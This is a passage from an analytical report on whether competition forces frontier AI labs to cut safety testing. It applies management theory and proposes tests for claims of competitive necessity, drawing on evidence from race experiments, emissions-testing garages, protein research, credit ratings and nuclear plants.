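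Copying of this kind can look like competitive pressure. Suppose three labs test their models for four weeks, and a fourth cuts its tests from eight weeks to four because that now seems normal. Its leaders may sincerely say they had to do this to compete. But perhaps no customer would have left over the extra four weeks. In that case, rivals influenced the decision without making the safer choice any worse for business.

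Researchers still count conformity as a real constraint on managers. In *Managerial Discretion*, Haj Youssef, Christodoulou and Dassler list it alongside inertia and environmental pressures. It is an odd constraint, though, because it may disappear as soon as one respected lab does something different and suffers no harm.

### Child's reply

John Child, a British management scholar, made the best-known case for strategic choice in 1972, before population ecology existed. He was arguing against researchers who thought that a firm's size, technology and surroundings determined how it had to organise itself. Child objected that they had left out the people who make the decisions, whom he called the "dominant coalition". He meant whoever holds the most power in the firm at the time, whether or not they have the most senior titles.

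Child thought that the dominant coalition has several kinds of freedom. One is that it can choose its environment by deciding which markets to enter and leave. An AI lab can sell to businesses, consumers or the military, and each wants different things from it.

A firm can also alter the environment it has chosen. Large firms lobby governments, sign long contracts with suppliers and make it harder for newcomers to enter the market. The labs pressing for a single federal AI standard in the United States are trying to alter their environment.

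A third freedom is deciding what level of performance is acceptable. A firm that fits its surroundings badly will probably perform worse, but as Astley and Van de Ven explain Child's point, its managers can set the standard low enough to leave room for goals other than money. Larch's limit of 3% of revenue for a safety measure was such a standard.

That argument has a limit, because the dominant coalition doesn't set every standard. A lender decides what counts as default, and a chief executive can't pay staff with money the company doesn't have.

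Finally, leaders act on their surroundings as they perceive them. If they believe a rival is three weeks behind when it is three months behind, they will feel pressure that doesn't exist. Jacob Coxon said that Anthropic sometimes seemed to suffer from "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which would be an error of this kind if he was right. The psychologist Karl Weick went further than Child and argued that managers partly create the constraints they later respond to.

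Choices can also become constraints. *A choice and inevitability framework in strategic management* (Tumidei, Alexiou and Bourne, 2021) describes a theory of how this happens. At first an organisation has many options. Then a critical event or decision favours one of them, and further decisions build on it. Eventually the organisation depends on that path for its results and finds it very hard to leave, though some organisations do. A lab follows this pattern when it signs long contracts for computing power and then needs income from new models to pay for them.

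Gopalakrishnan and Dugal (1998), in *Strategic Choice Versus Environmental Determinism*, compared the two positions and concluded that choice generally prevails. They added that regulation, the age of the industry, the size of the firm, its top managers and the passage of time can all increase or reduce how much choice managers have. Their conclusion is theoretical and does not establish how much choice the managers of any particular firm have.

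### Slack and managerial discretion

A firm with no spare resources can't afford to miss a sale. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March used the word "slack" for what an organisation pays its members beyond the minimum needed to keep them. They found that slack builds up in good years and cushions the firm in bad ones. For AI labs, it makes sense to use the word more broadly, for any money, staff, time or market lead beyond what the firm needs to survive.

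Slack allows a lab to be cautious but doesn't ensure that it will be. Leaders can use a four-month lead to run more tests or to extend the lead to six months. If a lab treats safety work as a use for spare resources, that work is likely to be among the first things it cuts when money gets tight.

In 1987 Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein tried to bridge the two sides with the idea of managerial discretion. Their answer to whether managers matter was that it depends on how much room they have. Hutzschenreuter and Kleindienst (2013), in *(How) Does discretion change over time?*, put the definition into symbols. Let $A$ be the set of options that a manager is aware of, and $Z$ the set of options that powerful parties such as owners would tolerate, which Hambrick and Finkelstein called the "zone of acceptance". Then

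$$\text{discretion} = A \cap Z,$$

the options that belong to both sets.

Suppose Larch's leaders have thought of three things they could do with their new model: release it now, wait six weeks, or sell it only to vetted customers at first. Larch's board and main lender would accept an immediate release, sales to vetted customers, or a delay that the rival had agreed to share, but they would not accept Larch waiting alone. So the leaders can choose only between releasing the model now and starting with vetted customers. The shared delay isn't an option for them because nobody at Larch has thought of it.

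If they hadn't thought of vetted customers either, they would have seen only one option. They could then have sincerely said they had no choice, even though the board and the lender would have allowed a safer course. Checking a claim of competitive necessity therefore requires asking how hard a lab's leaders looked for alternatives, as well as what its backers would have tolerated. Hutzschenreuter and Kleindienst argue that managers affect their own discretion through what they focus on, and attention is scarce. A chief executive whose week is full of the next release will probably think of fewer ways to delay it.

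Powerful parties also can't veto options they can't see, and Hutzschenreuter and Kleindienst note that complex and uncertain options may escape their control for this reason. Investors, for example, notice when a model comes out late, but few of them could tell whether the lab tested its safety well. A lab's leaders may therefore have considerable freedom over the quality of safety tests even when they have little over the release date. They can use that freedom to test more thoroughly than investors would like, or to cut corners without anyone finding out.

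Hambrick and Finkelstein expected managers' discretion to be high in a growing market and in a firm with abundant resources and a powerful chief executive. They expected it to be low in an oligopoly, where a few firms dominate, and in a large firm. The leading AI labs meet conditions on both lists. Their market is growing quickly and some have a lot of money, but there are few of them and they are getting bigger. A large firm has more spare resources, which increase discretion, and more inertia, which reduces it. Hambrick and Finkelstein thought inertia usually had the larger effect.

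There is some evidence that surroundings matter more than managers. For *Adaptive Latitude*, Koberg, Chesley and Heppard (2000) sent questionnaires to the chief executives of 1,050 firms that made aerospace equipment, electronic components or paper products, to find out why some firms make a wider range of changes than others, from new procedures to a new strategy. Characteristics of the environment had the greatest effect, followed by characteristics of the organisation. But the study relied on executives' perceptions of their surroundings, and an executive who feels trapped may try fewer things. The changes a firm made are also an imperfect guide to the changes it could have made.

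*Top Management Team Tenure and Organizational Outcomes* (Finkelstein and Hambrick, 1989) examined whether how long top managers had been in their jobs was related to how persistent and how conventional their firms' strategies were. It treated managers' discretion as something that could strengthen or weaken this link. The reasoning is that managers' personal characteristics should affect a firm's behaviour only where managers have room to act on them. If labs under the same pressure behave very differently depending on who runs them, that suggests their leaders have discretion.

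### Choice and determinism as separate dimensions

Most early writers assumed that the more power a firm's surroundings had, the less its managers had. Lawrence Hrebiniak and William Joyce rejected this in 1985. They argued that choice and determinism are separate dimensions, so that both can be high in the same firm, or both low. This gives four quadrants, which Tumidei and colleagues summarise along with the level of innovation that each should produce:

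| Quadrant | Grip of surroundings | Managers' choice | How the firm adapts | Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental selection | Strong | Minimal | It fits in or fails | Low |
| Differentiation or focus | Strong | Considerable, within limits | Within constraints | Medium |
| Strategic choice | Weak | Maximum | By design | High |
| Undifferentiated choice | Weak | Small steps only | By chance | Low |

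A wheat farmer who sells at the world price is in the first quadrant. He can't raise his price, and if his costs are too high he goes out of business. A big drug company is in the second. Regulators decide what it must prove before it can sell a drug, but the company decides which diseases to work on. A software firm with a popular product, no close competitor and plenty of cash is in the third quadrant, where firms have more freedom.

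In the fourth quadrant, nothing outside the firm stops its managers from doing what they like, but they lack the skills, plan or authority to do much. They make small changes without a clear direction. Someone who looked only at the firm's actions might think that the market had left it no choice.

Tumidei and colleagues also assign managers a degree of responsibility in each quadrant. Under strategic choice, it is total. Under environmental selection, managers are responsible only for understanding their surroundings and responding to them. In the differentiation quadrant, they are also responsible for how they change those surroundings. Under undifferentiated choice, Tumidei and colleagues give them little or no responsibility. That seems too generous, because the leaders of a lab that has money and time but no plan for delaying a model could have made one.

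Researchers have tested the scheme with mixed results. In the first test, *Choice and determinism*, Lawless and Finch (1989) looked for the four types of environment in 52 manufacturing industries. They then sorted 146 firms into groups with similar strategies and evaluated each group in each environment, to see whether the strategies Hrebiniak and Joyce recommended suited their intended environments. They found partial support for both the types of environment and the recommended strategies.

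The firms were spread very unevenly across the environments. Lawless and Finch suggested that a good match between strategy and environment may matter less to a firm's success than "market-selection". The phrase could mean that markets weed out firms, as Alchian thought, or that firms do well by picking the right market, which was Child's first point. The uneven spread fits both readings, since firms might have failed in the hard environments or chosen the easy ones.

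Marlin, Lamont and Hoffman got results closer to the theory, though with some discrepancies, in *Choice situation, strategy, and performance; A reexamination* (1994). Tumidei and colleagues later used data tracking organisations over time, and they say all four positions exist in practice.

So the scheme has some empirical support, but not as a way to judge excuses. Lawless and Finch studied how strategy relates to performance, as did Marlin and colleagues. Neither team examined whether a firm in the environmental selection quadrant could have taken a precaution that it skipped.

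### Where AI labs might fall

Hrebiniak and Joyce weren't writing about AI labs, and neither were the researchers who tested their scheme. Sorting labs into quadrants is therefore an extrapolation, and these placements of three imaginary labs are illustrations, not findings:

| Lab | Grip of surroundings | Leaders' choice | Likely quadrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rich leader with rivals a few months behind | Strong | Considerable | Differentiation or focus |
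| An indebted follower | Strong | Minimal | Environmental selection |
| A division of a profitable conglomerate | Weaker, while its parent pays | Depends on head office | Strategic choice or undifferentiated choice |

The rich leader faces strong pressure, but it has slack, so it can choose its customers, test for longer and hold back a model it is worried about. If its lead grew to two years, it would move towards the strategic choice quadrant. Anthropic in 2026 probably belongs in the rich leader's current quadrant, because it has cash and close rivals.

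The indebted follower faces the same customers but has no financial slack. If it misses a release date, it may also miss a loan payment. When the head of such a lab says that the company can't afford six more weeks of testing, that may well be true in the sense that the delay would ruin it. Its leaders still have one alternative: they can stop trying to build the most capable models and sell something cheaper or more specialised. They may also have had much more choice when they borrowed the money.

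A division of a conglomerate doesn't need to make a profit while its parent company is willing to fund it. Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet, and the AI researchers at Meta are in roughly this position. Whether the division's leaders have much choice depends on the parent company. Leaders with money and the freedom to act are in the strategic choice quadrant, while those with money but no clear purpose or authority may drift.

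However, if executives at the parent company fear that AI will destroy its main business, they may push the AI division harder than any customer would. The head of the division might then blame competition for a decision that those executives made and could have made differently.

A lab can fall into more than one quadrant. Hambrick and Finkelstein wrote that managers have many separate areas of discretion. Leaders with little say over how much computing power to buy may still be free to decide which customers get a new model first, how securely the lab stores its weights and how freely staff use a model before testing is finished.

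### Where the theory fits badly

These theories work best for industries in which no single firm matters very much. A wheat farmer, for example, can treat the price of wheat as given. But there are only a handful of leading AI labs, so each lab's environment consists largely of decisions made by the leaders of the others. When OpenAI decides to release a model, its strategic choice becomes an environmental pressure on Anthropic, and that pressure would change if OpenAI chose differently.

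Astley and Van de Ven also describe a collective-action view, which suits this situation better. On this view, organisations that depend on one another negotiate the rules and norms they will all operate under, and the manager's main job is to bargain. Joe Benton, the former Anthropic researcher, sees the labs in much the same way.

The labs' history is also very short. Population ecologists usually follow an industry for decades, and OpenAI is only about eleven years old. Hardly any leading lab has failed. The nearest case may be the start-up Inflection AI, where Microsoft hired away two of the three founders and most of the staff in 2024. It isn't obvious whether that counts as a failure, and even if it does, one case couldn't show whether careful labs fail sooner than others.

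The lack of failures doesn't show that caution is safe for a lab either. Suppose that two out of five labs are careful, and that caution raises a lab's chance of closing from 5% a year to 20%. The chance that all five survive for three years is

$$0.8^6 \times 0.95^9 \approx 0.17.$$

So even if caution made a lab four times as likely to fail in a given year, there would be about a one in six chance of seeing no failures in that time.

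Markets can punish a mistake only after it has done some damage. Alchian pointed out that trial and error works only when people can tell a success from a failure. If a lab takes a 2% risk of catastrophe every year, it has about an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one. If it does, it will look as successful over that decade as a lab that took no such risk, and more successful if cutting corners saved it time. Competition would then favour the more dangerous lab until the catastrophe happened, and a large enough catastrophe could put the careful labs out of business too.

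## How to test a claim of competitive necessity

Both sides can explain almost anything a lab does. If a lab releases a model early, its defenders blame its rivals and its critics blame its leaders. If it waits, its defenders can say that its lead was unusually long, and its critics can say that it could have waited before. Settling the dispute requires predictions on which the two views differ.

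The five tests below are original to this report, though some of their methods come from research on corporate climate targets and election promises. Here, a practice counts as forced only if a lab adopts it under threat of ruin, which includes permanently losing its place at the frontier. Otherwise, it counts as chosen.

| Test | If competition forced the practice | If the lab's leaders chose it |
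|---|---|---|
| Cost | The safer option would have ruined the lab or lost it a position it couldn't win back | The lab could have absorbed the loss |
| Variation | Labs under equal pressure act alike, whoever runs them | They act differently, in line with their leaders' views |
| Timing | Standards loosen after a rival's move and tighten when pressure eases | Standards follow the lab's own plans, or loosen and never tighten |
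| Scope | The lab drops only precautions that cost it a lot of time or money | It skips cheap ones too |
| Remedy | The lab seeks rules that would bind its rivals as well | It resists such rules, or supports them only in general terms |

Only the cost test deals directly with ruin. A lab might shorten its safety tests every time a rival released a model, even though it was rich enough to ignore the rival. This pattern would fit the timing prediction, but it would show only that competition influenced the lab.

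### What waiting would have cost

To apply the cost test, a researcher needs to know the lab's cash, debts, weekly spending and contracts. It also helps to know how close its rivals were and how many customers left after earlier delays.

Alder, a hypothetical lab, has a ten-week lead, $20 billion in cash and a finished model that will earn $200 million a week. Its safety team wants three more weeks of testing. Waiting would cost Alder $600 million in revenue (3 × $200 million), or 3% of its cash, and would shrink its lead to seven weeks.

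Now suppose Alder has a two-week lead and $1 billion in cash. The lost revenue is still $600 million, but that is now 60% of its cash, and the rival's model comes out a week before Alder's.

Whether this would ruin Alder depends on its costs and its customers. Suppose that it spends $200 million a week and has no other income, so it breaks even once the model is on sale. Suppose also that if the rival releases first, Alder's model earns only $150 million a week from then on. Changing the lead and the cash separately gives four cases:

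| Lead before testing | Cash before testing | Position after three weeks | Cash after three weeks | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | $20 billion | 7 weeks ahead | $19.4 billion | Alder breaks even |
| 10 weeks | $1 billion | 7 weeks ahead | $0.4 billion | Alder breaks even, with little to spare |
| 2 weeks | $20 billion | 1 week behind | $19.4 billion | Alder loses $50 million a week, which it could afford for more than seven years |
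| 2 weeks | $1 billion | 1 week behind | $0.4 billion | Alder loses $50 million a week and runs out of money in eight weeks |

The last case is the only one in which Alder could truthfully claim that three weeks of testing would ruin it, and only if it couldn't borrow or cut its spending. Even then, it could test for just under two weeks, release first and have about $600 million left, so competition would have forced it to give up only a little over a week of testing.

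Ronald Green sets a similar standard in *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?*. He asks for "a reasonable and impartial weighing of relative alternatives" to decide whether a business would suffer unavoidable harm by refusing to join in a bad practice. If every way of avoiding the hardship would put the firm out of business, he counts the harm as unavoidable. For Alder, an impartial weighing would have to include the options of borrowing money and of selling the model to a few vetted customers while the tests continued.

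A large cost doesn't necessarily come from competition either. With a ten-week lead, Alder would give up the same $600 million as it would with no rivals. Gan splits the incentive to race into three parts: impatience, the fact that other people bear much of the harm, and the contest with rivals. The first two would also affect a monopolist. Only the $50 million a week that Alder loses by coming second is due to its rival.

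### Whether labs under equal pressure act alike

For the variation test, a researcher would compare how several labs handled the same precaution in the same months, after matching them by lead, cash, debts and main customers. If one lab waits and does well, a lab in the same position that rushed will struggle to argue that waiting would have ruined it. If both rush, the result is harder to interpret, because competition may have forced them both, one may have copied the other, or their leaders may think alike.

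Matching the labs is difficult, and comparisons of political parties have a similar problem. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016) checked more than 18,000 election promises from 12 countries and found that parties governing alone were more likely to keep their promises than parties in coalitions. A simple ranking would have made the coalition parties look less honest, when they also had less power to do what they had promised. A ranking of AI labs would be unfair in the same way if it left out each lab's lead over its rivals and its cash.

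*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on safety promises they had made to the American government. The scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. This range is weak evidence of choice because many of the companies weren't competing to build the most capable models, so they weren't under equal pressure.

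### Whether standards move with the race

The timing test requires dated versions of each lab's safety framework, the length of its safety tests, and its rivals' release dates. The more informative part of the test is checking whether a lab tightens its standards again when a rival has a setback. A lab that was only using competition as an excuse would have no reason to restore a precaution once that excuse was gone.

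*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gives some reason to expect labs to respond to one another this way. Players in the experiment considered both what their opponent had just done and whether they were behind.

As with the dates of Amodei's essay and Anthropic's releases, some coincidences are inevitable when so much happens in a few months. The researcher should therefore choose the maximum gap to allow between events before looking at the dates, then compare the result with what chance would produce.

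A lab may also hear about a rival's plans early and loosen its standards before the rival's release. Or both labs may be reacting to the same thing, such as a research result that makes a new kind of model possible. Their standards would then move together even if neither was responding to the other.

### Which precautions go first, and which rules a lab supports

The scope test requires listing the precautions a lab could take, estimating how much time and money each would take, and finding out which ones the lab takes. Competition is a poor explanation for skipping a precaution that requires almost no time or money. Paying outsiders who report flaws may be one such precaution, and Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of it at eight of the 16 companies.

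A precaution that costs little money may still take up the time of a few engineers whom the lab badly needs elsewhere. A lab that cares only about its image would keep the cheap precautions that people can see. The most revealing precautions are therefore those that require little money and little staff time and are hard for outsiders to observe, such as limiting which employees can copy a model's weights. But these are also the ones with the least public evidence.

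The remedy test uses labs' positions on particular bills, their lobbying records and the political groups they fund. A lab may support a rule for everyone only to hold back its competitors, so the researcher should check whether the lab still supports the rule after falling behind.

A lab might oppose a bill because the bill is badly written, so opposition doesn't prove that the lab is insincere. A lab that supports a bill may still have had a choice in the past, since its leaders might want a general rule and also have had plenty of room to be more careful without one.

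### Hidden plans and mistaken beliefs

Outsiders rarely know how much testing a lab originally planned, so they can't easily tell whether competition reduced it. Suppose a lab tests a model for four weeks. Competition may have halved the testing if the lab had planned eight weeks, but not if it had planned four all along. The public record is the same in both cases. Lawsuits sometimes reveal internal plans, but only those of labs that are sued. It would be better for each lab to give its test plan to an outside evaluator before learning when its rivals will release their models.

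Leaders may also sincerely believe in pressure that doesn't exist. Tsang (2002), in *Self‐Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports*, studied letters to shareholders in 208 annual reports from Singapore and found, like an earlier American study, that companies tend to take credit for good results and blame outside conditions for bad ones. They may do this to look good, but managers who expected their plans to work may also honestly look outside the firm for the cause when those plans fail. Tsang notes that the earlier study's data didn't clearly favour either explanation.

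If a lab's leaders wrote down how far behind they thought each rival was, researchers could later compare those estimates with the rivals' releases. Honest forecasters make mistakes in both directions, so leaders who almost always expected rivals' releases earlier than they came were probably exaggerating the pressure to themselves.

### Pauses with other causes

A lab may pause because its lawyers fear a lawsuit, because a regulator has started asking questions, or because it is about to sell shares and an accident would lower their price. An observer who considered only competition might credit the lab's leaders with restraint or conclude that competition had eased. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that researchers need to establish how competition operates in the particular setting they are assessing.

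Anthropic postponed pretraining soon after its stock-market listing, so a test based on timing would have to account for the listing as well as competition from rivals. One could compare Anthropic with a lab that faced the same competition but had not recently gone public.

A pause made for reasons other than safety is still useful for the cost test. If a lab stops work for six weeks on its lawyers' advice and keeps its customers, it could probably have kept them through a six-week safety pause too. But the pause is much weaker evidence of what the lab's leaders would have done without that advice.

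### Famous cases are a bad sample

People who argue about AI labs usually pick well-known cases, which can be misleading, as *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) shows. The study covered all 1,041 firms in a large disclosure database that had set a long-term target for cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. By 2021, 633 had met their target, 88 had missed it and 320 had stopped mentioning it without disclosing the result.

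The news media covered 48 of the successes and three of the failures. Anyone who relied on the news would have put the success rate at 94%, although only 61% of the firms had reported success. All three failures in the news came from firms that had admitted them in their own reports, so the firms that got bad publicity were among the most honest.

With AI labs, the bias may go the other way, because journalists find an AI scandal more interesting than a missed emissions target. A researcher would still need to examine decisions that drew little attention, including releases nobody complained about.

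### A procedure for coding statements and acts

Researchers who study corporate and political promises have found ways to limit hindsight and selective memory. This procedure adapts several of them to claims of competitive necessity:

1. **List every decision before judging any of them.** The list might include every major model release and every change to a safety framework at the leading labs over three years.
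2. **Copy out each claim or promise word for word, with its date.** Keep only those specific enough to check. Thomson and colleagues counted an election promise only if it was detailed enough for them to test whether the party had kept it.
3. **Write down what would count for and against the claim before looking at what the lab did.** This includes how soon after a rival's move a change must come to count as a response.
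4. **Score words, promises, acts and spending separately.** The people who score a lab's acts should not see how it explained them.
5. **Judge the cost of waiting only from evidence dated before the decision.** Someone who knows that a model later caused an accident will find it hard to judge fairly whether the lab should have tested it for longer.
6. **Have two people score everything independently.** Publish the scores, the reasons for them and how often the two disagreed.
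7. **Record who reported each fact and whether anyone outside the lab checked it.**

*The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell* (Li, Trencher and Asuka, 2022) offers a model for the fourth step. The researchers counted climate-related words in the companies' annual reports from 2009 to 2020 and examined what the companies spent on fossil fuels and clean energy. They also scored promises and actions for each year, giving a company +1 for supporting a strategy, −1 for contradicting it and 0 if they found no evidence either way. Promises were much more common than concrete actions, which a single overall score might have hidden.

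The −1 matters because a lab could otherwise score well for publishing safety research while cutting its safety tests. Wang and colleagues used only 1 and 0, and gave a company credit for a step in the right direction even if it was also doing something that undermined that step.

Their study also shows how much scoring still depends on judgement. They broke eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the promises' own wording, and two of them scored each company on each question. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. If both had given a score of 1 about 53% of the time, the final average rate, they would have agreed on roughly half the scores by chance. On that assumption, their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect.

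They also relied only on what companies had published, so a 0 meant they had not found enough public evidence. A lab might have excellent security and say little about it for good reasons. The codes therefore need to separate promises a lab broke from promises nobody outside it can check.

They also need a code for promises that a lab quietly drops. In Jiang and colleagues' study, 63% of the firms that stopped mentioning an absolute emissions target would have missed it, according to their own emissions data. But some firms that went silent had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one, and a lab that does this should get a different code. Lu, Kim and Jiang suggest in *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* that announcing results on fixed dates, as companies do with earnings, would draw more attention to them. If labs set dates for reporting on their safety promises,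 it would be easy to notice when a lab said nothing.

For example, OpenAI has promised to acknowledge publicly any safeguard it relaxes because of a rival. If it announces such a change, coders can check the change against the conditions the company set. If it announces nothing, it may have kept its safeguards or relaxed them in secret, so coders should record "no public evidence" until someone with inside access has checked.

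Even a promise that a lab clearly kept may reveal little. Thomson and colleagues note that some opposition parties' promises come true because the governing party made the same promise, or because any government would have done the same. Similarly, a lab may keep a promise to do something its customers already demanded.

Parties that expect obstacles may make more modest promises to begin with. A lab that expects strong competition could likewise promise little and keep every promise, so researchers should score how demanding each promise is as well as whether the lab kept it.

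## Whether competition lowers safety in experiments and other industries

Frontier labs are too few and too new for anyone to measure statistically how competition affects their safety. Researchers have measured the effects of competition in a game about an AI race and in older industries, where thousands of firms or projects face different amounts of it. Competition often lowers standards in these studies, but not always, and some firms keep their standards up when others in the same market don't.

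### People playing an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people online and asked each to play a company racing to develop a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 players from 172 pairs.

In each round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more points immediately:

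| Player's choice | Points if the rival chose Safe | Points if the rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted nine rounds on average, and players didn't know which round would be the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won another 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

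Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and the game lasts nine rounds. Two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, she wins the race with a 10% risk of a setback, so she can expect about 99 points. Each player therefore wants to be slightly less careful than the other, but if both always choose Unsafe, each can expect only about 7 points.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 58% of the time. They chose it 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but the players weren't. Players' willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict their choices.

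Players seemed to respond more to what their rival had just done. After a rival chose Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing it were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65% to 70% of the time. Another analysis allowed for some pairs being riskier than others throughout. In that analysis, players who had just chosen Safe had only about 1.3 times the odds of switching to Unsafe after their rival chose it, and the result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs.

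The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a full step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, for example from 50% to 57%. This result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. Domingos and Han acknowledge that they looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need testing in a new experiment.

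Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas the worst harms from AI could fall on people outside the race.

### Garages that pass dirty cars

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them at a fixed price. Garages can't compete on the price of the test, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

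Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after controlling for the car's model, age and mileage and the neighbourhood. Only 7% of cars failed, so this is roughly one extra pass for every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed.

Garages in crowded areas might pass more cars for other reasons, such as better-maintained vehicles. Bennett and colleagues made several comparisons that count against this:

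- Some garages test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates didn't rise when other garages were nearby.
- Mechanics could cheat more easily on cars built before 2001, because the test rules for those cars were looser. Nearby rivals raised the pass rate for these cars but had almost no effect on newer ones.
- Owners of luxury cars seldom switch garages, and competition had little effect on whether their cars passed.
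- New garages, about three quarters of which closed within two years, reacted several times as strongly to nearby rivals as established ones did.

Together, these comparisons are good evidence that competition for customers caused the leniency, though Bennett and colleagues say they can't be certain because garages choose where to open.

The difference between older and newer cars matters most for AI policy. The same garages tested both and faced the same rivals, so a test that was harder to cheat apparently removed most of the effect of competition. Stricter limits do less if garages can still cheat. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

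Competition may also lead carmakers to cheat. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research linking fiercer competition to more cheating on emissions. The researchers measured competition by each carmaker's market share and by the number of similar models a buyer could choose instead.

### Scientists who race to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 protein structures in a public database that includes scores for how well each structure fits the experimental data. They used facts known before the work began to predict how often other scientists would cite each structure. They compared promising proteins (at the 90th percentile of predicted citations) with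 unpromising ones (at the 10th).

Promising proteins were over 60% more likely to attract teams racing each other. Scientists finished the structures of these proteins about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took about 1.8 years. The structures were also about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, roughly enough to move one from the middle of the field to the bottom quarter.

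To check whether promising proteins are just harder to work on, Hill and Stein controlled for the size and complexity of each protein, which shrank the gap in quality by only about a tenth. They also looked at publicly funded groups that aimed to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and published only about 20% of their structures in journals. In these groups, quality fell less as proteins became more promising. The proteins should have been about as hard for them as for anyone else, so the difference probably comes from racing.

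Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that randomly varied how competitive a project appeared. Researchers said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks when they thought they had more competition. This is the study's clearest causal evidence, though what scientists say in a survey may differ from what they do in the laboratory.

Hill and Stein also compared projects led by the same scientist, because careless scientists might be drawn to the most fashionable proteins. About three quarters of the gap in quality remained, though the difference in speed was no longer statistically clear. A scientist may therefore work carefully on one protein and hurry another, which suggests that character alone doesn't explain the poor work.

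Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a discovery were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although they received less attention than the winners. People apparently rush and cut corners even without the winner-takes-nearly-all prize that most race models assume.

Later teams usually repaired the damage by working out the same structures again. This has cost an estimated $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971, more than it would have cost for the first team to slow down. After an AI catastrophe, there might be nobody left to repair the damage.

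### Judges who depend on the people they judge

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. For decades Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business, until a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, found that as Fitch gained market share, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting which borrowers would default.

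Becker and Milbourn relied largely on differences in Fitch's market share between industries, but Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. In 2015, Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang accounted for hidden differences between industries and found no evidence that Fitch's growth had inflated ratings. The rating agencies therefore provide weaker evidence than the garages, although the incentive to please a paying client is much the same.

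American liver-transplant centres also competed by exaggerating. Bennett and colleagues describe research by their co-author Jason Snyder, who found that centres facing competition made patients look sicker than they were, for example by admitting them to intensive care unnecessarily. This moved their patients up the waiting list, but rival centres did the same, so the livers went to much the same patients as if every centre had been honest. A rule that stopped all centres from exaggerating would therefore have changed little about who got a liver, but a centre that stopped alone would have put its own patients at a disadvantage. AI labs describe their own position in a similar way.

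### Airlines and nuclear plants

Airlines and nuclear plants are more like frontier AI because their mistakes can kill many people. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose compared the profits and safety records of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and other safety incidents, especially if they were small.

This fits the idea that a firm short of money spends less on safety, but Rose measured profits, not competition. An airline can lose money because its rivals are strong or because its managers are bad, and bad managers may also cause accidents. The United States removed most controls on airline fares and routes in 1978, which made the industry much more competitive. In a later review, *Fear of Flying?* (1992), Rose found no evidence that deregulation had made flying less safe.

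The nuclear industry is a better test. Starting in the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to companies that charged market prices for electricity. A utility under price regulation could usually recover its costs from customers, while the new owners kept the profit from running a plant more cheaply. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

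In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman compared changes in safety records at the nuclear plants that utilities sold with changes at those they kept, using measures such as fires and workers' exposure to radiation. The plants that were sold did not become less safe, improved on some measures, and also produced more electricity.

One likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, and many dangerous faults also stop it from running, so the new owners had a commercial reason to prevent them. The owners would have struggled to hide other faults, because federal inspectors work permanently at every site and can order a shutdown.

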